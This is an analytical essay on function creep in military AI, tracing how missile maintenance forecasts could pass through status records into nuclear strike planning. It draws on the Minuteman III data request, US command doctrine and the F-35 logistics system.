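# Function creep in military AI: how maintenance and monitoring tools come to shape nuclear launch decisions

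## What function creep means and how nuclear forces are commanded

Function creep is the gradual extension of a system's role beyond the purpose its owners approved, without a fresh decision that weighs the new role. Scholars of surveillance and technology law have long used the term. In nuclear forces, it describes how AI that a military adopts for a bounded use, meaning one limited task with a stated user and output, could come to influence launch decisions. No public evidence shows that any state has let AI make such a decision. Lin (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command. Much of the subject must therefore be inferred from how nuclear forces work and from the history of other military systems.

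Suppose an air force buys predictive maintenance software for its land-based missiles. The software uses sensor readings and repair records to estimate which parts will soon fail, and gives mechanics a list of parts to replace. After a year the forecasts have proved good, and the maintenance squadron starts copying them into the record of force status, which shows the weapons, platforms and crews available for use. A missile with a likely guidance fault now appears there as doubtful before anyone has opened it up. Planners at headquarters use force status to assemble strike options. They move a target from the doubtful missile to a bomber, which takes hours longer to arrive, or they drop an option that needs more missiles than the record shows as available. The maintenance software has then affected which options a leader later sees, although nobody approved it for that use.

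The example is invented, and no public record shows an AI tool following this whole route. The last steps, however, are ordinary practice. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, lists the operational availability of delivery platforms and the status of friendly forces at the moment of use among the factors that planners weigh. Anything that changes the records of these factors can therefore change the options.

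### Creep, mission creep and open expansion

Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". In the missile example, the software's proper activity is to tell mechanics what to replace. The change is transformative because a list of strike options is a different kind of thing from a list of spare parts, and imperceptible because every step looked like a small convenience. It is contestable because people with good reasons to object never had the chance. Koops also found that people who use the phrase are pointing out that a change which looks linear is not, and demanding a debate about it.

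He grouped the idea with several older ones, including ratchet effects, slippery slopes and "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. Reverse adaptation fits military planning well, because a staff that has a daily availability forecast will tend to find questions to answer with it.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, objects that definitions such as Koops's make creep look like an exception. It argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, and that creep is how they normally operate, for political as well as technical reasons. This objection concerns how often creep happens and who is to blame more than what the term means, so the definition still holds. If the essay is right, a reviewer who approves a maintenance tool should expect it to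 acquire other uses rather than wait for signs of misuse.

Mission creep, a phrase soldiers know better, differs from function creep. *The Problem of Mission Creep* (Kvernbekk, Bøe-Hansen and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the tendency of military actions to broaden beyond their original scope. Its large-scale example is Afghanistan, where an offensive against Al-Qaida had turned by 2008 into a campaign to build a stable and prosperous democracy. Function creep instead changes what people use a tool for, and the force's mission can stay the same, as the missile wing's does in the earlier example.

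Their account of causes does apply here. Missions widen from below when troops improvise in response to local conditions, and from above when governments add goals. They grow faster when both happen at once. A maintenance tool could face both pressures, from mechanics who find its forecasts useful and from a headquarters that wants one availability figure for the whole force.

Formal approval does not settle whether an expansion is open or a case of function creep. In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi traces half a century of Swedish surveillance law. A law from the early 1970s allowed preventive phone-tapping of foreigners whom the state wanted to deport for links to terrorism but could not send home, usually no more than three people a year. Official inquiries in 1988 and 1989 considered wider powers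 and rejected them on principle. In 2007 the Security Service obtained a broader mandate, which the government defended as no great departure because rules for the deportees already existed. A 2012 law gave law enforcement agencies access to communications metadata on their own authorisation.

Naarttijärvi thinks the series can count as function creep, even though all of it happened in public legislation, because legislators approved each step without weighing how the technology had changed. He found that they kept reusing the same assessment of how intrusive metadata was, almost word for word, while the data went from landline numbers to the minute-by-minute location of mobile phones. The inquiries of the late 1980s, by contrast, treated the wider use as a new question and answered it.

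The same test works for a weapons programme. If reviewers had examined the missile forecasts as an input to planning, asked how often a wrong forecast would remove a sound missile from an option, and then approved that use, the result would be an authorised expansion, though possibly an unwise one. If they had signed a renewal that repeated the original maintenance assessment, it would still be function creep, because they would not have assessed the forecasts' use in planning.

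Naarttijärvi also distinguishes safeguard rollbacks, in which the purpose stays largely the same but the protections around it weaken. For example, an air force might once have opened up a missile to check every forecast, and now check only one in twenty, while still using the software for the same task.

### The five functions of nuclear command and control

To judge whether a tool has moved from one part of the nuclear system to another, one must first define the parts. US doctrine has the best-documented definitions, which Shanahan (2025) sets out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear operations. In the United States, that authority belongs to the president. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used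 to exercise it. Both belong to the nuclear enterprise, which also includes the weapons, the missiles and aircraft that deliver them, the submarines and bases, and the supporting infrastructure.

Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, divides NC2 into five functions. The table shortens his definitions and pairs each with a use of AI that Lin, or Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, treat as possible. None of these uses is known to be in service in nuclear forces.

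| Function | What it covers | A possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and logistics of nuclear forces and weapons | Forecasting which parts will fail |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for nuclear use | Finding the best flight path for a cruise missile |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events | Combining sensor data that could signal an air attack |
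| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about nuclear use | Offering commanders courses of action |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to execute or terminate an operation, or to destroy or disable weapons | Routing command messages through a network under attack |

The handbook chapter and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020), the US military's joint doctrine for nuclear operations, assign the same five functions to NC3. The difference is mostly in wording, since NC2 is the activity and NC3 is the system used to carry it out.

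The first row of the table includes maintenance, so by that definition a tool that predicts missile faults is part of nuclear command and control from the day it arrives, before any function creep. This point depends on Shanahan's wording, because the handbook chapter lists the five functions without defining them. But the US Department of Defense also supports it by counting the people who maintain weapons and delivery systems among NC3 personnel, alongside operators and security staff. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, however, list maintenance, storage and transportation as one kind of support for nuclear operations and NC3 as another. Even so, a policy of keeping AI "out of nuclear command and control" is ambiguous. Read literally, it would forbid using AI to predict when valves will wear out, and if its drafters mean something narrower, they have to say which functions they mean.

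NC3 is also large and loosely bounded. Shanahan counts more than 100 NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone, and Saltini and colleagues cite estimates of more than 200 across the armed services. Most of these systems also serve conventional operations. Sensors, networks and platforms that appear in no official diagram of NC3 feed information into it as well. Some links between the five functions are deliberate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 5119.01C* (2007) required that improvements to the system preserve the ability to retarget weapons and "force report back", the flow of messages from the forces up to their commanders.

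Other nuclear states organise command differently. Saltini and colleagues describe a simpler Chinese system without the burden of Cold War hardware. In India's two-tier authority, the prime minister chairs the political council, and Pakistan's National Command Authority relies on a military secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division. The five functions are American categories, but they apply reasonably well to these different organisations because any state with nuclear weapons has to keep them working, plan for their use, watch for attack, decide, and transmit orders.

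### How much time a decision allows

Only the president can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons, and the Joint Chiefs say the decision draws on recommendations from the secretary of defense, military commanders, other advisers and allies. The time for this consultation depends on the scenario. In a launch on warning, leaders fire their missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the incoming warheads explode. Shanahan says they would have only minutes to decide. In a slower crisis, leaders may have days or weeks.

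A commander who doubts the availability record can telephone the missile wing and have someone check if there is a week to decide, but has to rely on the record if there are only ten minutes. The Joint Chiefs want employment options prepared before a crisis begins, so a leader who decides in minutes is choosing among options that staff may have worked out months earlier from the status record at that time. An error in that earlier record can therefore affect a decision that leaves no time to check it.

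### Four stages of automation and two directions of creep

The five functions show where a tool sits in the system but not how much of the work it does there. A scheme from human-factors research, set out in 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, helps describe that share. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. A machine can take over any of these stages.

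Applied to the missile software, the stages look like this:

- acquiring information: sensors log temperatures and voltages in the guidance unit;
- analysing it: the software turns the log into a probability that the unit will fail within thirty days;
- selecting a decision: the software recommends that the missile come off alert for repair;
- acting: the software changes the missile's entry in the status record and orders the part, with no mechanic involved.

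All four stages can occur within force management. A highly automated tool can serve a function far from launch, while one used in the decision-making function might only gather documents.

A tool can creep along either scale. It can move to a more sensitive function, as when planners start using a forecast meant for mechanics. It can also move to a later stage within the same function, as when software that used to display a probability starts to recommend a repair and then to update the record by itself.

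A tool can move towards a more sensitive function without any change to its code, data or output, simply because someone new starts reading the output. An engineer who audits the software would not find this change. The way nuclear systems connect makes such moves easy. Saltini and colleagues describe early warning (the detection and assessment of a possible attack), decision support (software that assembles, ranks or recommends information or options) and targeting as a continuous cycle in which each draws on the output of the others.

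Moves towards a later stage more often leave a record, since someone has to write the feature that makes recommendations or switch on the automatic update. They can also happen through neglect. If the procedure requires a mechanic to confirm each forecast, but mechanics confirm them all without reading them, the software is in effect making the decision.

Lin treats predictive maintenance as one of the safer uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise, because errors there "might result in minor inconveniences". He also thinks a use is less risky when people have time to review the output and can compare it with a clear ground truth. His judgement is sound when the missile software is used by mechanics, who can open the missile and see whether the part was bad. It no longer applies once the software's forecasts shape strike options, because those conditions are no longer met. Nobody can observe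 whether an option left off a list would have worked, and the person who might have questioned the omission may have only minutes to do so.

By then the software has acquired a launch-relevant function, meaning that its output can change whether, when or how leaders order nuclear use. It acquired this function through planning and has no part in force direction, which transmits orders to fire. If it has also crept towards a later stage and now updates the status record unaided, a forecast based on data from the silo sensor can shape the list of options without anyone having looked at it. The leader would still make the final choice, as several nuclear states' pledges of human control require, but would choose from that list.

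## What AI does in nuclear forces today

Most public information about AI in nuclear forces concerns the United States, and much of it comes from contract announcements, requests to industry and officers' speeches. These sources are better evidence of what a military wants or has bought than of what it uses. They are most concrete about force management and contain only proposals for force direction.

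### Force management: the Minuteman III request

In July 2026 the US Air Force asked industry about an AI agent that could bring together the records of its land-based nuclear missiles. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using other software. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment*, the missile programme keeps its data in about 60 disconnected systems, from shared networks to local hard drives, and cannot govern them centrally. Staff therefore spend many hours on questions such as when a part may need replacing. The Air Force wants the agent to build a single interface that pulls in design drawings, maintenance data and other records, and displays them in near-real time. The Air Force would negotiate with the contractor how much manual compilation the tool must save.

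The Air Force wants AI that can query and assess the data as well as display it, according to GovDash's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)*, a summary of the official notice. The tool would therefore acquire and analyse information, the first two of the four stages of automation. The notice is market research and does not commit the Air Force to a contract. Breaking Defense reported in August that responses were due that month, but GovDash lists 8 October 2026, so the Air Force may have extended the deadline.

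Few limits on the tool have been published. The first phase covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and the Air Force could later extend the tool to information classified as secret. Breaking Defense found no role for AI in launching or operating the missiles, and officials say such decisions belong to humans. However, leaving a role out of a notice is weaker than forbidding it. The work statement attached to the notice may set tighter limits, but neither account reports any. A security review for the possible move to secret data would check whether the tool protects the data, but could overlook who uses its answers.

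The missiles' age explains much of the demand. The Air Force first deployed the Minuteman III in 1970 and still has 400 of them, and some parts are already obsolete. According to Defense News' *US Air Force wants more armored transporters for ICBM warheads* (2026), the replacement missile, Sentinel, has run into design problems and cost overruns, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that the Minuteman III may have to serve until 2050.

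The Air Force wanted a single view of its missile force before it requested an AI agent. McCrea's *Minuteman III program embraces digital sustainment tool* describes a contract for a data hub that would, among other things, "visualize the health of the ICBM fleet". The Air Force now says that earlier attempts at a central digital system failed, but it has not said publicly whether this hub was one of them. A view of the whole fleet's health is close to a record of force status, so even a tool that stays within its stated purpose could produce information that planners would want.

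Air (2026), a company formerly called Govini, says its AI platform already supports the missile programme. Its press release announced a $31 million contract that runs to June 2029 and said the company had supported the Minuteman III since 2022. The platform is meant to find gaps in the supply chain and deal with obsolete parts, and it will also help the Air Force buy Sentinel. This work is also force management. Breaking Defense notes that it is unclear how the platform would work with the proposed agent.

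Some suppliers advertise wider uses from the start. AIwire (2022) reported on Virtualitics' predictive maintenance software for bombers and land-based missiles. In the accompanying press release, Jeff Taliaferro, a retired Air Force major general, said the software would improve daily decisions and "even more importantly deployment decisions". Virtualitics also makes a tool that plans munitions storage for Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and missiles. According to Defense and Munitions' *Virtualitics secures US Air Force Global Strike Command renewal*, planned additions would let the tool adapt storage plans to changing mission requirements and real-time operational data.

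These are sales claims, and the command's bombers also carry conventional weapons, so the storage tool is weak evidence about nuclear storage. But the claims support the AI Now Institute's argument that such systems normally take on new functions, and buyers have often already heard about the next function when they approve the maintenance one.

Officers have proposed predictive maintenance for the command network as well as for the missiles. At a 2025 symposium covered in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Colonel Ryan Rose of the US Space Force suggested using historical data to predict maintenance needs, plan upgrades and reduce unexpected interruptions. This proposal fits best under force management, although Shanahan's definition mentions maintaining forces and weapons, not radios and satellites.

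### Planning, monitoring and decision support

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear operations, gave the clearest public statement about planning. According to TWZ, he said in November 2024 that if the president asked how to carry out an instruction, he would like to return with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also said AI could help him understand the status of his forces. Faster planning would give leaders more time to think, but staff would have less time to question the records behind the options.

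A month earlier Cotton had said that the US military was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex, time-sensitive situations. These tools would serve the decision-making function. He insisted that AI must never make the decisions itself and that his headquarters would never have a machine like the one that runs the missile force in the film *WarGames*. His statements establish that the work was under way, but not which tools were being developed or whether any were in service.

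Pathfinder, a situation-monitoring system, combines sensor data for the command that defends North American airspace. More recently, in September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, sought software for similar work. The software would detect, classify and attribute space and missile threats, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026). The unit wants data to reach a display or query within five seconds, and ideally within two. The software should present results to people and also pass them directly to other machines in command-and-control workflows. ExecutiveGov describes no nuclear role for the software, but early warning also involves detecting and classifying missiles.

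General-purpose chatbots are hard to assign to a single function. According to *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026), the Pentagon made a version of ChatGPT available for work with controlled unclassified information in August 2026. The Minuteman agent would also start with controlled unclassified information, so a missile engineer could in principle ask either one similar questions, unless the programme's own rules forbid it.

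Government agencies were still piloting generative AI tools when Shanahan wrote about them in 2025. He feared that the tools' output could enter a general assessment and later reach nuclear planners without being labeled as AI-generated. He therefore wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options.

### Force direction: the path of a launch order

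At the same 2025 symposium, Major General Ty Neuman, who directed plans and requirements at Global Strike Command, made the proposal most closely tied to launch. He said AI should find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national command authority, through which the president orders a strike, to what he called the "shooter". Signals would be travelling in a hundred directions, he said, some of the paths might be compromised, and a human operator would be unable to tell which was safest.

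This is a networking task, similar to what routers do with ordinary internet traffic, but it is part of force direction because it helps carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The software would choose the order's route but would not decide whether to issue the order. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of US nuclear command, explains the "always/never" rule, which requires that weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order. A bad route threatens the "always" half because a valid order could arrive late or not at all. The software would threaten the "never" half only if it, or someone who had broken into it, could also create or alter messages.

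Neuman also wanted a human in the loop, meaning a person who must act before a system's output takes effect. He described that person's job as making sure the transmitted data is exactly right. By his own account, however, the operator cannot judge the path, so he or she could catch a garbled message but would have little basis for rejecting a poor route. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, on the same panel, said the president would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, which can be true even if software chooses how the order travels.

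Rose's maintenance idea could also be combined with Neuman's routing idea, although neither officer proposed this. Software that picks a path would work better if it could use forecasts of which links were about to fail. A forecast that engineers had approved for scheduling repairs to a radio relay would then help determine the route of a launch order.

### Other nuclear states

The public record is much thinner elsewhere. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official at the US National Security Council, called states' integration of AI into their militaries "a well-kept secret" in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. For China, the United Kingdom and France, the best-known public statements are about keeping nuclear decisions under human control and give no information about maintenance, monitoring or planning software. Russia has an automated command system that dates from the Soviet period,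 before modern machine learning.

Three of the main surveys of the field name no AI system in service in the nuclear forces of Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India or Pakistan. Two are by Lin and Shanahan. The third is Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. This is weak evidence that those countries have held back, because the same activity would be easier to see in the United States, which publishes procurement notices and whose commanders testify before Congress, than in a more secretive state.

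### Lin's six conditions for a lower-risk use

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives six conditions for judging whether a use of AI is less risky. Lin mentions predictive maintenance under only one of them, low stakes. The table applies all six to the hypothetical missile software from the previous section, first as a reviewer would see it at approval and then after a later change.

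| Condition | Fault forecasts at approval | After a later change |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | A wrong forecast wastes a part or an inspection | Planners drop a sound missile from an option |
| Commercial analogue | Airlines also forecast faults in their aircraft | No business uses such forecasts to assemble strike options |
| Time for review | A mechanic can check before replacing the part | A leader must choose within minutes |
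| Clear ground truth | Opening the missile shows whether the part is bad | Nobody can test an option that staff left out |
| Separability | Mechanics can return to a fixed inspection schedule | The squadron no longer has the staff to run that schedule |
| Mitigation of failure | A second inspection corrects the error | The error has spread to records the inspector never sees |

The middle column shows that predictive maintenance meets all six conditions, which explains its good reputation. Lin thinks a use makes more sense the more conditions it meets, but he does not combine them into a score because they have no common scale.

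But that column describes the use only at the time of approval, and any of the conditions can lapse later. Lin offers them as criteria for judging a given deployment, so reviewers could apply them again each year.

The comparison with commercial airlines needs particular care because it can still look valid after the others have failed. Airlines will keep forecasting faults however the Air Force uses its forecasts. Their experience supports the method of prediction, but it doesn't show what happens when a planner relies on the result. Lin similarly warns that civilian efforts do not always carry over directly to military needs.

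A tool may become harder to separate from a programme because it works well. The Minuteman agent is supposed to reduce manual compilation. If it succeeds, fewer people will practise finding records across the 60 systems, and after some years the programme could struggle to function without it. The Air Force could prevent this by keeping enough trained staff and running exercises without the agent, but it would lose some of the savings that justified the purchase.

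Neuman's routing proposal does much worse on the same conditions. Commercial networks are a close analogue, and the military could keep fixed routes as a fallback or send the order along several paths at once. But the stakes are extreme, and the operator has almost no time for review. The ground truth is also incomplete, because a receiving crew can confirm that a message arrived, but an intruder on the path may leave no sign. A reviewer can therefore use the conditions to tell safer proposals from more dangerous ones, but only if the reviewer knows how the system will actually be used.

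### The dispute over how far integration has gone

Two assessments published in September 2025 appear to conflict. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal nuclear command and control (NC2) decision procedures, though he thought indirect integration through neighbouring systems "all but certain". Mishra and Reiner wrote that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades.

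In June 2026 the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told the defence publication War on the Rocks that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In September 2026 Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise.

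Much of the disagreement comes from what each writer counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner include rule-based programs, which apply instructions that people wrote in advance. Missile warning systems use such rules to identify a launch from sensor data and pass the result to human operators for validation. If these programs are AI, AI has been in NC3 since the Cold War. Hays traces the same history to the air defence computers of the 1950s but calls it automation, and considers recent machine learning fundamentally different. Shanahan focuses on newer technology such as computer vision, language models and agents. These writers could disagree about whether a warning system contains AI even if they agreed on how it works.

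An executive order of September 2026 directed US departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most of their documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. The new term covers ordinary data tools, so readers who find it in a nuclear programme's papers could infer little about how capable the software is.

Williams and Shanahan also draw different boundaries around the nuclear system. Williams includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support and the wider information environment, and notes that many of these uses have already appeared in the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. Shanahan would treat much of this as adjacent to NC3. If software examines satellite images of an adversary's missile bases, Williams can count it as AI entering the nuclear enterprise and Shanahan as indirect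 influence, but both worry about the same effect on a leader's judgement.

Even official lists of NC3 functions differ. The five in the US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Hays quotes, run from detecting an attack to the "management and direction of nuclear forces" and do not mention maintenance. The Minuteman agent belongs to NC2 under Shanahan's definition of force management, but whether it fits the 2022 list depends on what "management" covers. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on the policy of human control, told ChinaTalk that "no AI in NC3" was a "profoundly wrong" version of what a national commission on AI had recommended. The commission wanted to restrict AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons, and McGuire expects AI throughout the rest of the system.

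Some differences would remain even if everyone agreed on terms. Shanahan's claim about intentions is hard to reconcile with earlier public statements by US officers. Earlier in 2025 Neuman had said that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3, and Cotton's written statement to Congress had mentioned opportunities to move towards adopting AI in the "nuclear systems architecture". A panel remark and a statement of ambition do not amount to a programme, so it is safer to rely on Hays's narrower finding that, by January 2026, the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

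Mishra and Reiner give less evidence of current use than their wording suggests. They list predictive maintenance, translation and operator training among current applications, and Pathfinder is a real system with a known operator. But one of their machine-learning examples is US Army research on algorithms for constrained environments, which has no stated nuclear use. Several other entries describe what a type of software can do without naming a force that has it.

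It is also unclear how quickly AI is entering nuclear forces. Mishra and Reiner see momentum in official language, since the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly and Strategic Command called for it by name in a 2025 statement. Scharre and Depp describe the Pentagon's priorities as intelligence analysis, general planning, operations and office work. These accounts can both be right, because commanders can become more enthusiastic about a technology while their department spends its effort elsewhere. The Minuteman request of July 2026 fits either account because it brings an AI agent into a nuclear weapons programme, but only as market research for a data tool.

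Better records would resolve some of this uncertainty. ExecutiveGov reports that Air Force Materiel Command, the parent of the centre that issued the Minuteman request, plans to spend about six months cataloguing its data and AI uses, and to log every AI use in an Air Force registry. The registry could show which tools the missile programme has and what each was for when it was registered. To reveal function creep, it would also need to record who later uses each tool's output.

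## How maintenance data reaches strike planning

In the invented missile wing described earlier, a fault forecast changed the options a leader saw. To reach the leader, it would have to pass through eight steps: sensor reading, failure probability, threshold, work order, availability flag, force status report, allocation of weapons to targets, and the options themselves. At most of these steps, someone converts the information into a form that suits the next user, and some of the doubt about it disappears.

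### From a sensor reading to a list of options

Suppose a sensor in one missile's guidance unit records a slight drift in voltage. Only the forecasting software uses this reading, and unless its designers have allowed for faulty sensors, the software treats the drift as real. It compares the drift with past repairs and calculates a 35% chance that the unit will fail within thirty days. Maintenance engineers use this probability, but they cannot tell from the number alone whether it is based on two hundred past failures or three.

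Engineers cannot inspect every missile that has some chance of failing, so they set a threshold, say 30%, above which the software opens a work order. The schedulers who plan the week's repairs then see the same order for a 35% chance as for a 95% chance. If a needless inspection wastes an afternoon and a missed fault could disable a missile, engineers will choose a low threshold and accept many false alarms. Strike planners who later use the result are relying on a threshold chosen for repairs, although a false alarm does far more damage to a strike plan than to a repair schedule.

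The mechanic who receives the work order can open the missile and check whether the forecast was right. If the squadron waits for that inspection before it changes the missile's availability flag to "unavailable," the flag records a known fault. If the software changes the flag as soon as it opens the order, the flag records a forecast with a one-in-three chance of being right. The wing's operations staff use the flag to decide which missiles they can count on, and they see "unavailable" in both cases.

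Headquarters staff combine the flags from every wing into a force status report. A total of 373 available missiles out of 400 does not show how many of the other 27 have confirmed faults and how many are waiting for an inspection. Planners use the report to allocate weapons to targets, leaving out the unavailable missiles. If they still had the 35% figure, they could keep the missile in the plan and assign a second weapon to its target. The leader and a few advisers see only the options that remain, so they have no reason to ask about the voltage reading.

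### Documented and inferred links

Public evidence supports some of these links much better than others, and part of it comes from aircraft.

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading to failure probability | Documented for aircraft | Air Force maintenance programmes, many of them experimental |
| Failure probability to threshold | Inferred | A yes-or-no alert needs a cut-off |
| Threshold to work order | Documented as an aim | Forecasts exist so that mechanics can replace parts early |
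| Work order to availability flag | Documented for the F-35 fighter | One application tracks both repairs and aircraft status |
| Availability flag to force status report | Inferred | Accounts of automated status reporting do not describe its inputs |
| Force status report to allocation | Documented in doctrine | Planners weigh the availability of delivery platforms |
| Allocation to options | Partly documented | Doctrine wants options ready before a crisis; how staff revise them when missiles drop out is an inference |

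The Air Force already uses forecasting software to help sustain the engines of its T-38 trainers and C-130 transports, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). Its F-16 programme is experimenting with tools that identify the parts most likely to ground a jet, which is close to forecasting availability. Officials expect to bring AI maintenance tools to the B-52, a nuclear-capable bomber, within a year. However, most of the service's efforts are still experiments or market research, and one general said he needed to know where vendors' data came from because bad data would give bad answers.

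The weakest link is the middle one, where a flag set by a maintenance unit enters a nuclear force status report. Saltini and colleagues say that modern nuclear command systems include automated reporting that tracks readiness "without manual polling", so staff need not ask each unit for its figures. They do not name such a system or say what data it uses, and they acknowledge that they inferred parts of their account from open sources. Their account makes automatic status reporting plausible, but it gives no evidence that a fault forecast, as opposed to a fault that a mechanic has confirmed, has ever entered such a report.

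In November 2024, General Cotton said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that AI could save a lot of time in working on intelligence products and in understanding "what's the status of my forces", as quoted by TWZ. Earlier in the talk he had separated planning and efficiency from decision-making, and he evidently counted force status among the things AI could safely help with.

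Cotton wanted to offer a president options within minutes, which would require an up-to-date record of the forces available to staff. He therefore documented a demand for faster status data at Strategic Command, but he did not say where the data would come from or whether it would include maintenance forecasts.

Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools to continuously generate and reprioritise strike options as new intelligence arrives. When staff revise a plan every few months, someone may notice a wrong availability flag in this record before the next revision. If software rebuilt the options whenever its inputs changed, the same error could alter them within minutes.

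### An invented example with 400 missiles

The Minuteman III force has 400 missiles, but everything else in this example is hypothetical. Suppose that 2% of the missiles, or 8, have a fault. The forecasting model catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the 392 sound missiles. A software update later raises the share of sound missiles wrongly flagged to 15%.

| | Before the update | After the update |
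|---|---|---|
| Faulty missiles flagged | about 7 | about 7 |
| Sound missiles flagged | about 20 | about 59 |
| Total flagged | about 27 | about 66 |
| Chance that a flagged missile is faulty | 27% | 11% |
| Faulty missiles missed | about 1 | about 1 |

Most of the flags are false even before the update, although the model catches 90% of faults. Sound missiles outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the sound ones produces more flags than the faulty ones do.

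The 27 flags are useful as work orders. Mechanics inspect 27 missiles instead of 400 and find seven of the eight faults, losing some time on the 20 unnecessary inspections. When the same flags are used to decide which missiles are available, the model performs just as well, but 27 missiles are removed from the plan, about 20 of them sound.

After the update, about 39 more missiles appear unavailable at once. The maintenance squadrons would notice a longer queue. If they could inspect five missiles a day, they would need about two weeks to check all 66 flagged missiles, compared with less than six days for the original 27.

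If the update arrived during a crisis, headquarters could easily mistake its effects for sabotage. Ageing parts usually fail one at a time, so when 39 missiles drop out on the same morning, staff will look for a common cause. A cyberattack would explain it, and so would a component that an adversary had tampered with before delivery. If the false flags happened to be on missiles with parts from the same batch, tampering would seem even more likely. The engineers who know about the update may work for a contractor and not know that anyone at headquarters is using their forecasts.

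Checking the missiles might not settle the question. The forecast concerns failure within the next thirty days, and a missile that its crew reports is working normally today can still contain a sabotaged part. Staff would have to find out about the update itself or wait for the inspections.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, describes a related danger. In its example, a technical problem cuts off a headquarters from several early-warning sensors. An AI system flags the loss as a likely attack, and a leader decides to escalate. The study also describes the pressure on leaders who fear losing their nuclear forces to an enemy attack before they can use them. A status report that showed one missile in six missing could create some of that pressure without any enemy action.

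The example requires three failures to occur together: the forecasts reach the status report without an inspection, the update goes ahead during a crisis, and nobody who knows about the update speaks to the people who are alarmed. Each of these is preventable. The more realistic danger is that a drop in availability would appear to confirm other ambiguous signs, since it would not normally be enough on its own to persuade a government that it was under attack.

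### The F-35's logistics software as a gatekeeper

In the case of the F-35 fighter, maintenance software controlled whether people could use a weapon. The aircraft's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) contained more than 65 applications, which supported maintenance, spare parts, training and mission planning. According to *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), F-35 policy required an aircraft to be electronically "complete" before flight. This meant that ALIS had to hold all the electronic records for certain parts, which tracked, among other things, how long those parts could remain in service. If a record was missing, the jet could be grounded even if nothing was wrong with it.

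Users at all five US bases that auditors visited said that records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing. When this happened, ALIS signalled that an aircraft should stay on the ground, often when maintainers knew that the parts were safe and correctly installed. Users at one base saw up to 400 record problems a week during six months of 2019. The Pentagon's inspector general found that 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered to one location in June 2018 came without electronic records.

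Defense News' *Bad data in F-35 logistics system resulting in lost missions* reports that the Pentagon's testing office attributed some of the errors to contractors who did not rely on ALIS for their own work and so did not always enter information correctly. A mechanic whose repair notes end up in a nuclear planning system could likewise have little stake in their accuracy and no way of knowing how much depends on them.

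Squadron leaders could accept the risk and fly anyway. At one base they commonly approved flights by aircraft with more than 20 bad records, although practice varied by location and type of part. These units resisted automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. They probably did so because their maintainers had the aircraft in front of them, whereas a planner at a distant headquarters would have only the record.

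Users warned GAO that squadrons that kept overriding false alerts might one day override a real one. Users also kept separate records because they did not trust ALIS, and those at one base estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year. One commander generally made his maintainers fix data problems before a flight but said that in a war his squadron would carry out its missions regardless. A plan based on peacetime availability would therefore have undercounted the aircraft he was prepared to send.

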